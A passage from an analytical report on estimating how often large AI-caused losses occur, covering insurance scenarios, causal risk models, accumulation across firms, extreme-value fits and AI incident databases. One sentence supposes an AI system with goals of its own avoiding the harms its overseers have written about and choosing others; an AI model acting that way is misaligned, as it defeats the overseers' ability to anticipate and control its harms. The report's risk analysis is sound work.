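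The detail makes the task possible, because an insurer can look up which customers are inside the affected area and add up what it would owe them. An AI scenario would need similar detail, such as a list of the customers who rely on a particular model, which few insurers could produce. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in "silent" cover, policies that neither mention nor exclude AI.

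The precedent also covers only half of the proposal. Carpenter and colleagues note that the exercise mainly involves estimating losses. A return period requires a probability, which is harder to estimate.

Detail makes a scenario's probability even harder to estimate. The chance of that exact bomb on that corner at 11 o'clock on a given Tuesday is practically zero. To be useful, the scenario has to represent a wider class, such as all radioactive bombs in large American cities, and someone has to decide what the class includes. Two underwriters who define it differently will give different probabilities even if they agree about terrorism.

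### The comparison with an observer of past events

Carpenter and colleagues compare their method with an analyst who relies on observed events and notices an imagined risk only with some probability π. If imagined events occur at a rate λ and cost ξ on average (here ξ is an average loss, not the shape parameter), the analyst's estimate of yearly losses falls short of theirs by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

In the invented record, four losses a year averaging $85 million cost $340 million a year. Suppose underwriters study the grid attack and estimate a rate of 0.02 a year and a cost of $20 billion, which adds $400 million a year and brings their total to $740 million. An analyst with a 25% chance of noticing the risk would estimate $440 million on average, $300 million less than the underwriters.

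Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall a bias, but they measure it against their own estimate rather than the true hazard. Suppose the true rate is 0.002 a year, a tenth of the underwriters' figure. Expected losses are then $380 million a year. The underwriters' estimate is off by $360 million, while that of the analyst who mostly ignored the scenario is off by only $60 million. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even a biased choice of scenarios is better than none, but this holds only if the underwriters' numbers are roughly right. Their model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that these average out to zero, so they add noise without pushing the total up or down.

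The observer in this comparison also uses a weak method, multiplying the average frequency by the average loss without fitting the tail of the loss distribution. Comparing variances requires the variance of losses to be finite, but the cyber-loss fits suggest that it is infinite.

The basic model has a constant event rate, so it shares the main weakness of the stationary methods. Carpenter and colleagues extend it by letting each type of risk begin at a different time. If a type of incident became possible two years ago and has happened once, its estimated rate is 0.5 a year, instead of the 0.1 that a ten-year average would give. This is an improvement for new technologies, but the rate is still constant after a risk begins, so the average will again be too low if the hazard is growing. If a risk has begun but caused no event yet, the formula gives zero, so the estimate again depends entirely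 on the underwriters.

The extension also lets the ordinary analyst become more alert over time. In that case, formal speculation helps most in the early years. Carpenter and colleagues list complications they leave out. Attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method, and damage to a power grid could spread to transport and finance. An AI system with goals of its own might avoid the harms its overseers have written about and choose others, which would be a reason to keep some scenarios secret.

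### Multiplying along a path

A causal risk model puts a number on each step of a scenario. The analyst estimates how often someone or something starts down the path, then the probability of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened:

hazard rate = n × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Suppose criminals try to spread malicious code through an update to widely used business software, and let n be the number of times per year that such an attempt starts. The numbers in this example are invented.

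| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 20 |
| Attackers get into the supplier's systems | 2% | 10% |
| They alter an update without the supplier noticing | 20% | 20% |
| The update spreads widely before anyone stops it | 10% | 10% |
| Total losses reach $1 billion | 25% | 25% |
| **Billion-dollar incidents per year** | **0.001** | **0.01** |

AI shortens the return period for this path from 1,000 years to 100. The analyst can reach that estimate even if no billion-dollar loss has ever occurred, and can use a different kind of evidence for each step. Police records may help estimate the number of attempts, and tests of AI models may help estimate the chance of a break-in. For other paths, the probability of a step could come from forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, who estimated how likely a model is to give a rare harmful answer.

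Errors also multiply, so if each of the five numbers in the last column could be wrong by a factor of two, the return period could be anywhere from 3 to 3,200 years. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, so a more typical combined error is a factor of about five. That is still narrower than the range from the tail fitted to 40 losses, which ran from about 9 to 11,000 years. But this depends on my assumed factor of two, and nobody has data showing that the experts' errors would be that small.

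Each step's probability must also be conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose the average success rates are those in the table, but half of the attempts come from skilled groups, which are nine times as likely as the others to succeed at each of the three middle steps. Most of the attackers who get past one step are then skilled, so they do better than average at the next. The hazard is about 0.029 a year (one incident every 34 years), almost three times the figure from multiplying the averages.

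A full model adds up many paths, so its total is too low if it misses paths that nobody thought of, and too high if it counts one danger twice under different descriptions. Dark speculation has the same difficulty. In one formula, Carpenter and colleagues add the expected losses of all the scenarios for a risk, and in the next they average them. With ten scenarios that each cost $10 billion and occur once in 1,000 years, the sum is $100 million a year and the average is $10 million. Adding is right for separate events, and averaging is right for ten versions of the same event.

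### When one model fails for many firms

Losses that hit many policyholders at once are the strongest reason for insurers to use scenarios. Insurers call this accumulation.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss every year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million, and the chance of more than 30 claims is less than one in a million. Now suppose 400 of the firms use the same AI model, and their 1% risk comes entirely from a fault that would hit all of them at once. Each firm's risk and the insurer's average yearly loss are unchanged, but about once a century the insurer will owe more than $4 billion in a single year.

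There is a 90% chance that ten years of claims would not include that fault. The record would then contain about six claims a year, each for $10 million, and no statistical method could infer from it that a $4 billion year was possible. The insurer could discover that possibility by asking which customers use the same model.

According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the large models that agents run on. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* identifies shared agent software as another possible cause of simultaneous claims. Using several providers may not fully separate the risks. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* describes a report that argues narrow testing encourages different models to behave alike.

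Losses can also accumulate without a fault in a shared model. Trout and colleagues describe large numbers of agents setting off failures in one another. Allianz has a category for losses that AI does not cause but that last longer or cost more because a firm depends on AI and has no adequate fallback. A cloud outage could cause such losses at many firms.

RAND identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause accumulation losses across insurance lines. One event can lead to claims under several types of policy. In 2024, criminals used deepfake video calls to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that such a claim could involve crime, cyber and social-engineering cover. An insurer that calculates its exposure separately for each line could miss its total exposure to a single event.

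### The $100 billion disaster

News reports have attributed a much larger figure, about $100 billion in direct damage from an AI catastrophe, to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC certifies and insures AI agents and led the work by Trout and colleagues. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) presents the figure as the company's estimate, but Rosanes more accurately calls it a scenario rather than a forecast.

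In their summary, Trout and colleagues suppose that a disaster causes about $100 billion in direct damage. They argue that insurers could then withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, regulators react harshly and investors pull out. Together, these reactions could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. The $100 billion loss is an assumption, and the summary doesn't give its probability or return period.

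The number is still useful for a stress test. It is about 1,000 times the roughly $100 million in insured losses that Allianz thinks current cases could reach. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to struggle but cope with catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, and think governments would have to cover most of the cost of much larger ones. They compare the aftermath to that of the 11 September 2001 attacks, which caused more than $40 billion in insured losses. Insurers then restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the risk.

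Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and point out that AIUC benefits if demand for AI insurance grows. That is a reason to check the assumptions, especially the step from $100 billion to several trillion, which depends on how insurers, investors and regulators would behave.

### How insurers price without a claims history

Insurers already sell some AI cover. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling, who has found very heavy tails in cyber losses. He recommends pricing from scenarios, defining cover narrowly and keeping policy limits low.

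For routine losses, tests can partly replace claims data. Trout and colleagues would estimate a customer's expected loss from the measured performance of its AI system and how much the customer uses it, then adjust for safeguards and sector. Suppose an agent handles a million refunds a year, tests find a costly mistake in one of every 20,000, and the average mistake costs $400. The expected loss is 50 mistakes at $400 each, or $20,000 a year. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, measure risk separately for each task an agent carries out for a customer.

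The insurer must then add a charge for accumulation, which the tests do little to help estimate. According to Risk & Insurance, current methods don't measure whether failures would affect many policyholders at once. Companies that model catastrophes for insurers are trying to fill this gap with scenarios. One such company is CyberCube, for which Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum set out a framework with six families of AI events in *AI Catastrophe Risk*.

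Limits and exclusions reduce how much an insurer needs to know. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re insures against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. With that limit, the insurer doesn't need to know whether a customer's worst loss would be $1 billion or $20 billion. But a limit on each policy doesn't cap the total loss across policies. A shared failure that exhausted 1,000 policies of that size would cost $50 billion.

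Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, at least for now. Many insurers exclude more than this. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability filings across 49 US states by mid-2026. An insurer that excludes a risk does not have to estimate its return period, but the businesses that lose cover still face the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are in effect regulating AI by withdrawing from it.

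### Checking the probabilities

Critics of scenario methods can object that nobody will know for decades whether the probabilities were right. Suppose one team gives a billion-dollar incident a return period of 100 years and another gives it 500. Ten years without an incident have a probability of 90% under the first estimate and 98% under the second, so they are only weak evidence for the second. It would take almost 290 years without an incident to favour the longer return period by ten to one, even if the hazard stayed constant.

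Defenders can reply that a causal model also makes predictions about earlier steps, which happen more often than the disaster itself. In the software example, the model with AI predicts 100 attempts, ten break-ins and two altered updates over five years. If investigators found 30 break-ins instead of ten, the analyst would triple the estimated probability that an attempt leads to a break-in, and the return period would fall from 100 years to 33. An altered update that someone catches before it spreads is a near miss, which provides evidence about a disaster that has not occurred. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool data on near misses as well as incidents to allow this kind of learning.

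This reply works best for the early steps. The model predicts only 0.2 widely spread updates in five years, so the last two probabilities would remain almost untested. Even for the early steps, the rates may change faster than anyone can measure them. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If so, break-in rates from five years ago would describe much weaker systems.

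Writing out the steps also shows people where they disagree. Two experts who give return periods of 100 and 500 years may find that they disagree only about how fast suppliers can stop a bad update, and they can then look for evidence on that. They could not identify the source of their disagreement from the return periods alone.

A causal model can also help a regulator compare safeguards when the return period is very uncertain. If suppliers halve the chance that an altered update spreads widely, they halve the hazard from that path, whatever the other probabilities are. But attackers may then switch to a different path, which the model will include only if someone has thought of it.

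## How much a short record reveals about the largest events

Ten years without a billion-dollar AI incident provide little evidence about whether the return period is 100 years or 500, but they make very high rates unlikely. If incidents follow a Poisson process with a rate of λ a year, the chance of no incidents in T years is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so after T years without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T.

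If ten years pass without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.3 incidents a year, or one every 3.3 years, and the lower bound is zero. Lowering the upper bound to one every 100 years would take 300 years without an incident. The upper bound is the same for every severity that the record doesn't contain. After ten years with no loss of $1 billion or more, it is 0.3 a year both for losses of at least $1 billion and for losses of at least $100 billion, although the larger losses can't be more frequent.

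Growth in use weakens the bound further. If AI use doubled every year and the risk per hour of use stayed the same, about half of all use took place in the final year, and the ten years contain only about two years of use at the current level. The upper bound on the current rate is therefore 3/2, or 1.5 incidents a year.

The threshold method should reveal more than this because it also uses smaller losses. It is easiest to check whether a few years of data are enough when the true tail is known, or when the estimate can be compared with a later disaster.

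### Short samples from a very long record

In *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, Patel and Schneider tested extreme-value methods on a simulated planet covered by ocean. They ran the simulation for 250 years and discarded the first two. Places equally far from the equator have the same climate on such a planet, so the researchers could join the records of 52 of them into a single series of 12,896 years.

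They took the wettest day of each year at about 40 degrees latitude and fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the whole series to get reference values for ξ and each return level. Then they cut the series into slices of 10, 30, 50 or 100 years, fitted each slice separately and compared the results with the reference values.

The typical 10-year slice underestimated return levels for all return periods beyond about ten years. The estimates also varied greatly. For the 1,000-year level, the middle half of the estimates spanned 28.6 mm of rain with 10-year slices, 12.8 mm with 30-year slices and 6.8 mm with 100-year slices. Errors in ξ of about 0.25 in either direction caused most of the error in the return levels.

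Patel and Schneider conclude that the bias generally disappears once a record is 30 to 50 years long. That is true of the median of many slices, but a single slice of 30 or even 50 years could still give a return level 20% too high or too low.

The direction of the bias depends on the sign of ξ. Where ξ was negative, estimates from short slices were too low, because the slices rarely included values near the upper limit. In the few places where ξ was positive, the estimates were slightly too high. The fits to cyber losses all gave ξ above 0.5, so an insurer shouldn't assume that a short AI record will make the tail look too light.

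Patel and Schneider also used 500 years of simulated data from a more realistic climate model. With 30 years of data, estimates of the 100-year rainfall had a bias below 1% in regions where ξ was under 0.5. But in some dry regions with a higher ξ, estimated return levels were still badly biased with 50 years of data. If AI losses have a tail like that of cyber losses, the recommended 30 to 50 years may be too few.

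If an analyst fits each of many short records separately, taking the median of the estimates does not remove the bias. Fitting one distribution to all the data, as Patel and Schneider did with their 52 places, can remove it, but only if the records are independent and share a distribution. AI losses from different countries or industries may not be independent, because many firms use the same models, and may not share a distribution, because firms face different risks.

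The invented AI record has 40 losses over ten years rather than ten yearly maxima, so its bias may differ from that of the 10-year slices.

A distribution can fit a short record closely and still underestimate the largest events. In *OECD/NEA/CSNI/WGEV Benchmark*, Hamdi and Rebour (2022), of the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, generated 100 values from a known formula and fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to them. The fit looked good and the confidence intervals were narrow, but the estimated 500,000-year level was 1.90 metres, compared with a true level of 3.35 metres. Part of the error probably came from the sampling, since they drew return times between 1 and 100 years and the formula gives only 1.5 metres at 100 years. An exponential tail, which matches the formula, gave 3.19 metres. The confidence intervals accounted for chance in the sample but not for the possibility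 that the fitted curve was the wrong one.

### The 1999 rainfall in Venezuela

In December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day on the coast of Venezuela, almost three times the previous record. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) reports that analysts had applied simple extreme-value methods to the earlier data and found no particular cause for concern.

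The choice of model can make a very large difference in such a case. Suppose the yearly maximum has a location μ of 50 mm and a scale σ of 20 mm (both numbers are invented). The table shows three possible values of ξ.

| ξ | 50-year rainfall | Return period of 410 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gumbel) | 128 mm | about 66 million years |
| 0.2 | 168 mm | about 2,060 years |
| 0.4 | 238 mm | about 190 years |

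A few decades of data may not be enough to choose between the 50-year levels, which differ by less than a factor of two, yet the return periods of the 410 mm storm differ by a factor of more than 300,000. An analyst who uses the Gumbel model, as Ben Abdallah did at Le Havre, rules out the two shorter return periods in advance. Estimating ξ allows for a heavier tail, but a single best estimate still leaves out other values of ξ that fit almost as well.

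A Bayesian analysis averages the storm's yearly probability over all three values of ξ. If each value is equally likely, the average is about 0.19% a year, or a return period of about 530 years. The heaviest tail contributes more than 90% of that probability. Accounting for uncertainty about ξ therefore gives an extreme event a higher probability than using the middle estimate alone.

A companion study, *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modeling* (2003), used a Bayesian model that allowed for this uncertainty and for differences within the rainfall process. The model gave the 1999 storm a sizeable probability, so planners could have expected such a storm to occur within a reasonably short time. Heavy rain on successive days made the disaster worse, and analysing rainfall totals over longer periods led to broadly similar conclusions.

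Both studies appeared after the disaster, so neither tested its models with a real forecast. Coles and Pericchi remark that it is easy to be wise after the event. The case is still a strong argument against fixing ξ at zero for AI losses without a good reason, but it is weaker evidence that a Bayesian model would have given the right return period.

### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear power, unlike rainfall, has operators who learn from disasters, and its record is several times as long as that of AI. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) estimates how often nuclear accidents of different costs occur. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) summarises the data, which cover 216 events between 1952 and 2014 at reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and other facilities. Of these events, 104 cost at least $20 million.

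The rate of these larger events per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped significantly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and then stayed at around 0.003 a year, or just over one event a year across the world's 388 reactors. An earlier version of the study, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), compared a steady decline of about 5% a year with separate trends before and after Chernobyl. The separate trends fitted better, and neither showed a significant decline on its own, which suggests a sudden drop more than a gradual one.

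After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost of events above $20 million fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became much heavier, with ξ between about 1.7 and 2. The researchers think that better safety measures suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. More complete reporting of small events may also explain part of the fall in the median.

According to the 2015 version, the frequency of the 44 larger events before 1980 fell exponentially as cost rose. An analyst who fitted an exponential curve to them in 1980 would have concluded that a loss like that of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, about $166 billion, was practically impossible. Whether the distribution later changed or the early record was misleading, the analyst could not have estimated the tail from those three decades of accidents.

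The published study gives a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, and of one like Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years. If the accident rate is constant, these median waits correspond to return periods of about 87 to 216 years for Fukushima and 14 to 29 years for Three Mile Island.

Even these ranges may be too narrow. With 388 reactors, a rate of 0.003 and a ξ of 1.8, the return period of a Fukushima-sized loss is about 120 years. The 2015 version fitted the tail to 59 losses after 1980, which gives a 95% range for ξ of roughly 1.4 to 2.4. Across that range, the return period varies from about 35 to 435 years, before allowing for errors in the rate or the costs. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

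The largest accidents may also follow a different pattern from the smaller ones. Didier Sornette calls such events "dragon-kings". In the 2015 version, four of the 15 largest radiation releases form a cluster well above the curve that fits the others, perhaps because an accident becomes uncontrollable once it passes a certain point. A test favoured a separate group for radiation releases (p = 0.04), but the evidence for costs was weaker (p about 0.1). *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings, but notes that its tests lose power when applied to the 20 largest events.

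An AI failure that spreads beyond anyone's control could likewise lie far above the curve fitted to smaller losses.

The cost data are another weakness. The estimated cost of Chernobyl rose from $32 billion in the 2015 version to $259 billion in the list for the published study, which Hakner (2016) gives in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*. With the same rate and a ξ of 1.8, this revision alone lengthens the return period of a Chernobyl-sized loss from about 50 years to about 160. The costs also depend on incomplete records and on a contested value of $6 million for each death.

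Because the mean loss is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, an analyst has to assume a maximum loss to calculate an average, and no accident on record shows what that maximum should be. If Fukushima is the worst possible accident, the 2015 version puts the average cost at about $1.5 billion per event, and about the same per year. If an accident could be ten times worse, the average rises to $5.4 billion per event, and if it could be 100 times worse, to $20 billion.

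Some nuclear experts reject this approach, arguing that every reactor is different and that the industry changes its designs and procedures after each accident, so past events do not come from a fixed distribution. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem with all their customers and still find stable patterns. Their results partly support the critics, since both the rate and the cost distribution changed. Wheatley and colleagues also did not account for safety improvements after Fukushima.

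The nuclear industry's usual alternative, probabilistic safety analysis, assigns probabilities and costs to failure scenarios. Wheatley and colleagues report that almost all statistical studies find that it underestimates the risk. Its defenders say the method is sound but that most analyses leave out accidents with external causes, such as the tsunami that struck Fukushima. Replacing AI incident data with causal models could lead to similar underestimates.

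### Wars

An analyst may also want to know whether a hazard has fallen. For example, the relative peace since the Second World War seems to be evidence that large wars have become less likely. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested this idea, and a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), describes the method and results.

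The data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a Poisson process. The sizes of the 51 largest wars followed a power law with a tail about as heavy as that of nuclear accidents, equivalent to a ξ of about 1.9.

Clauset calls a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years, so the rate had apparently halved.

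Clauset tested whether chance could explain the peaceful period after 1939 by simulating histories in which the hazard never changed. Each simulation kept the real starting dates and drew the size of each war at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful.

This test allows for people having noticed the peaceful period only after it happened. A simpler calculation treats the starting year as fixed in advance. If the 24 large wars were equally likely to start in any year, five or fewer would start between 1940 and 2003 about 10% of the time, so this calculation also gives only weak evidence of a change.

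Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003. If large wars kept occurring only once every 12.8 years, the lower rate would take about 100 more years to become statistically significant. If no large wars occurred at all, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might shorten the wait.

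*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates an average wait of 136 years between conflicts with at least 10 million casualties, so seventy years without one is little evidence that they have become rarer. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, quotes an earlier writer who still thought wars were becoming rarer just after nearly forty years of peace had ended.

Clauset says that these results rule out a dramatic change in the hazard, but not a smaller one. The results also depend on counting deaths in absolute numbers. Dividing by the world's population would nearly always produce an apparent decline, because the population has grown so much. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds that wars have not become more severe despite that growth, which some readers could see as progress and others as no change.

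A company that cites several years without a catastrophe as proof that its AI safeguards work makes a similar argument from much less data. It would need other evidence, such as tests of the safeguards or a fall in smaller incidents with the same cause.

### What ten years of AI losses could bound

Suppose that in the invented record of 40 losses above $10 million, one loss exceeded $350 million and none reached $1 billion. If the record is complete and the hazard has not changed, the counts alone give these 95% ranges, with one-sided upper bounds in the last two rows:

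| Losses above | Number in ten years | Possible rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40 | 2.9 to 5.4 |
| $350 million | 1 | 0.003 to 0.56 |
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |
| $20 billion | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |

The record gives a useful estimate of how often losses exceed $10 million. For losses above $350 million, the return period could be anything from about two to 400 years. For losses above $1 billion, an analyst could reject a claim that they occur every two years on average, because the chance of seeing none in ten years would then be less than 1%. The analyst could not use the counts to confirm that such losses occur less than once a century.

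Fitting a curve to the tail of the loss distribution adds information about larger losses only if the curve is right. Even then, the estimated return period of a $1 billion loss ranged from about 9 to 11,000 years. The record also cannot put a useful upper limit on the 100-year loss or the average yearly loss.

An insurer can estimate its average payout much more precisely if it limits what it pays. With the fitted curve and a limit of $50 million per loss, the 40 losses would cost the insurer about $115 million a year, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 35%. The limit removes the part of the tail that the record can't determine, but not the risk of a shared failure.

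Changes in the hazard are easier to detect for smaller losses. If the rate of losses above $10 million halved from four a year to two, an analyst would typically need about four more years of data to detect a statistically significant fall. Detecting the same halving for an event that used to happen once every ten years would take more than a century, even if the analyst knew the old rate exactly.

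## Whether reported AI incidents track the underlying hazard

The ranges for the invented record assume that it is complete. Ten years with no recorded severe incident give a 95% upper bound of 0.3 a year only if every severe incident would have been recorded. Otherwise the bound is 0.3 divided by the reporting probability, the chance that a severe incident gets recorded. If half of severe incidents go unrecorded, the bound doubles to 0.6 a year.

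### Three factors in one count

The expected number of recorded incidents per year is

C(t) = E(t) × r(t) × π(t)

where exposure E(t) times incidents per unit of exposure r(t) is the hazard rate, as before, and π(t) is the reporting probability. A count therefore measures the hazard only if the reporting probability is known.

Suppose AI agents work 10 billion hours in one year and cause 100 incidents per billion hours, of which 20% enter a database. The database gains 200 incidents. The next year it gains 400, which could happen in any of these ways:

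| What changed | Hours (billions) | Incidents per billion hours | Share recorded | Incidents that happened | Incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More use | 20 | 100 | 20% | 2,000 | 400 |
| More dangerous systems | 10 | 200 | 20% | 2,000 | 400 |
| More reporting | 10 | 100 | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
| All three | 20 | 40 | 50% | 800 | 400 |

In the last row, the count of reported incidents doubles even though the number of actual incidents falls by a fifth. The count alone doesn't provide the hazard rate an insurer needs, or the rate per hour a regulator needs to tell whether safeguards work.

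A good statistical fit doesn't show how many incidents went unrecorded. If incidents follow a Poisson process and each has the same independent chance π of being recorded, the recorded incidents also follow a Poisson process, at π times the true rate. The yearly counts could therefore pass every test of the model even if nine in ten incidents were missing.

Trends are easier to estimate than levels, because a constant reporting probability cancels out when an analyst divides one year's count by another's. Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods partly for this reason. But they note that databases built from news reports favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English over slow or diffuse harms. A shift in the kinds of harm that AI causes would therefore change the average reporting probability and distort the comparison, even if journalists behaved as before.

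Reporting that varies with severity also distorts the tail. Suppose losses follow a power law with ξ = 0.8, and the reporting probability doubles with every tenfold increase in the loss, from 12.5% at $10 million to 100% at $10 billion. The true tail exponent, 1/ξ, is 1.25, but among recorded losses in that range it is 1.25 − log₁₀2, or about 0.95, which corresponds to a ξ of 1.05. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the mean loss is infinite. If companies hide their largest losses, the recorded tail is instead too light.

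### A test on autonomous vehicles

California offers a rare chance to compare a public incident database with mandatory reports. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must also report their mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the autonomous-vehicle entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The paper gives the period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74.

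The AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Delays in press coverage don't explain the weak correlation. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the correlation rose to at most 0.199 and was never statistically significant.

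They also used each series separately to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The resulting labels matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, and those months automatically received a label that no month in the DMV data received. Agreement was still poor in the other 39 months, when the labels matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance.

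Small counts also limit the correlation. The study used 793 DMV reports, or about nine a month if they cover the 85 months. If the AIID had recorded a random 8% of them, and the monthly number of collisions had a standard deviation of five (an assumption), the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. That is a fairer benchmark than 1, but the AIID still seems to fall short of it, because the usual 95% interval around the measured correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.33.

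The AIID entries also include incidents outside California and some that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The test therefore shows that a category's raw count is a poor guide to collisions in California, but it does not measure what share of those collisions the AIID records.

The clearest failure involves Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the same period the AIID series rose, because the accident and the suspension attracted press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst relying on the AIID would have seen no sign that most of one company's exposure had disappeared.

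Abraham and colleagues then divided AIID incidents by miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, but this decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The 95% interval runs from a monthly fall of about 0.065 to a monthly rise of about 0.019. A monthly rise of 0.019 would have increased the rate by about 0.9 incidents per million miles over the four years, more than half its average.

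The researchers suggest that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater risk. That may be right, but the data are too sparse to rule out an increase in risk. Dividing by miles also removes only one of the three factors, leaving the incident rate multiplied by the reporting probability. The cars would therefore appear to become safer if newspapers reported a smaller share of minor crashes.

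The text of the entries was more useful than the count. Abraham and colleagues read only the AIID reports and identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as changes in the amount of driving. But they already knew the industry's history, so this was not a blind test.

### Severity ratings

A database could miss most minor collisions and still record severe incidents reliably. The autonomous-vehicle data can't confirm this, because none of the 75 incidents in the full series from 2014 to 2025 was rated severe. Of those incidents, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor and three substantial.

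The ratings are also unsuitable for measuring physical harm. The three "substantial" incidents were the Cruise accident, the Tesla allegations and a case involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018 were not among them. Abraham and colleagues explain that they used a field meant to describe the effect on national security, and that it seems to capture social or regulatory impact instead of injuries.

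They gave the four severity levels weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50. The weighted total rose slightly over time (p = 0.078), while the number of incidents was flat (p = 0.775). This could mean that incidents are becoming more serious, but three incidents with a weight of 10 contribute a sixth of the total, and moving the two fatal crashes to the top level would change the result completely. An analyst who needs a return period for deaths would have to count deaths in the original reports.

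### Deepfakes and the missing denominator

Abraham and colleagues also tried to build a measure of exposure for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). Their data contained 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025.

They measured exposure using GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can "star" a project to bookmark it. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They measured media attention by the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They then fitted a model that predicts each month's incidents from exposure, attention and a smooth trend over time, and looked for lasting changes in the gap between actual and predicted incidents.

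Abraham and colleagues found such a change in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The gap then stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months. They interpret this as a permanent move to a higher level of risk. They contrast it with autonomous vehicles, where a few identifiable companies can stop driving after an accident.

The date of the main break is less certain than it looks. Rerunning the analysis with different half-lives for the stars moved the break to February 2022 for half-lives of six and 12 months, and to September 2021 for 24 months, the value in the main analysis. The AIID had only about six deepfake incidents in the 20 months before March 2022, so one or two more news stories could have made a noticeable difference.

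GitHub stars are also a weak measure of use. People can star a tool without using it, one person with one tool can make thousands of fakes, and people who use commercial apps may never visit GitHub. From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. Yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk per use had fallen or stars had merely grown faster than incidents.

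The adjustment for media attention has a similar weakness. Months with search volume one standard deviation higher had 88% more incidents, other things being equal, though the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). Attention may lead journalists and volunteers to report more incidents. But a major deepfake scandal also makes people search for "deepfake", so the adjustment then removes some of the harm the analyst wants to measure.

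### Growth rates and forecasts of counts

The growth rate depends on the database. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Martin Eling compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found that their counts grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies a count by 3.7 and the higher one by 11.

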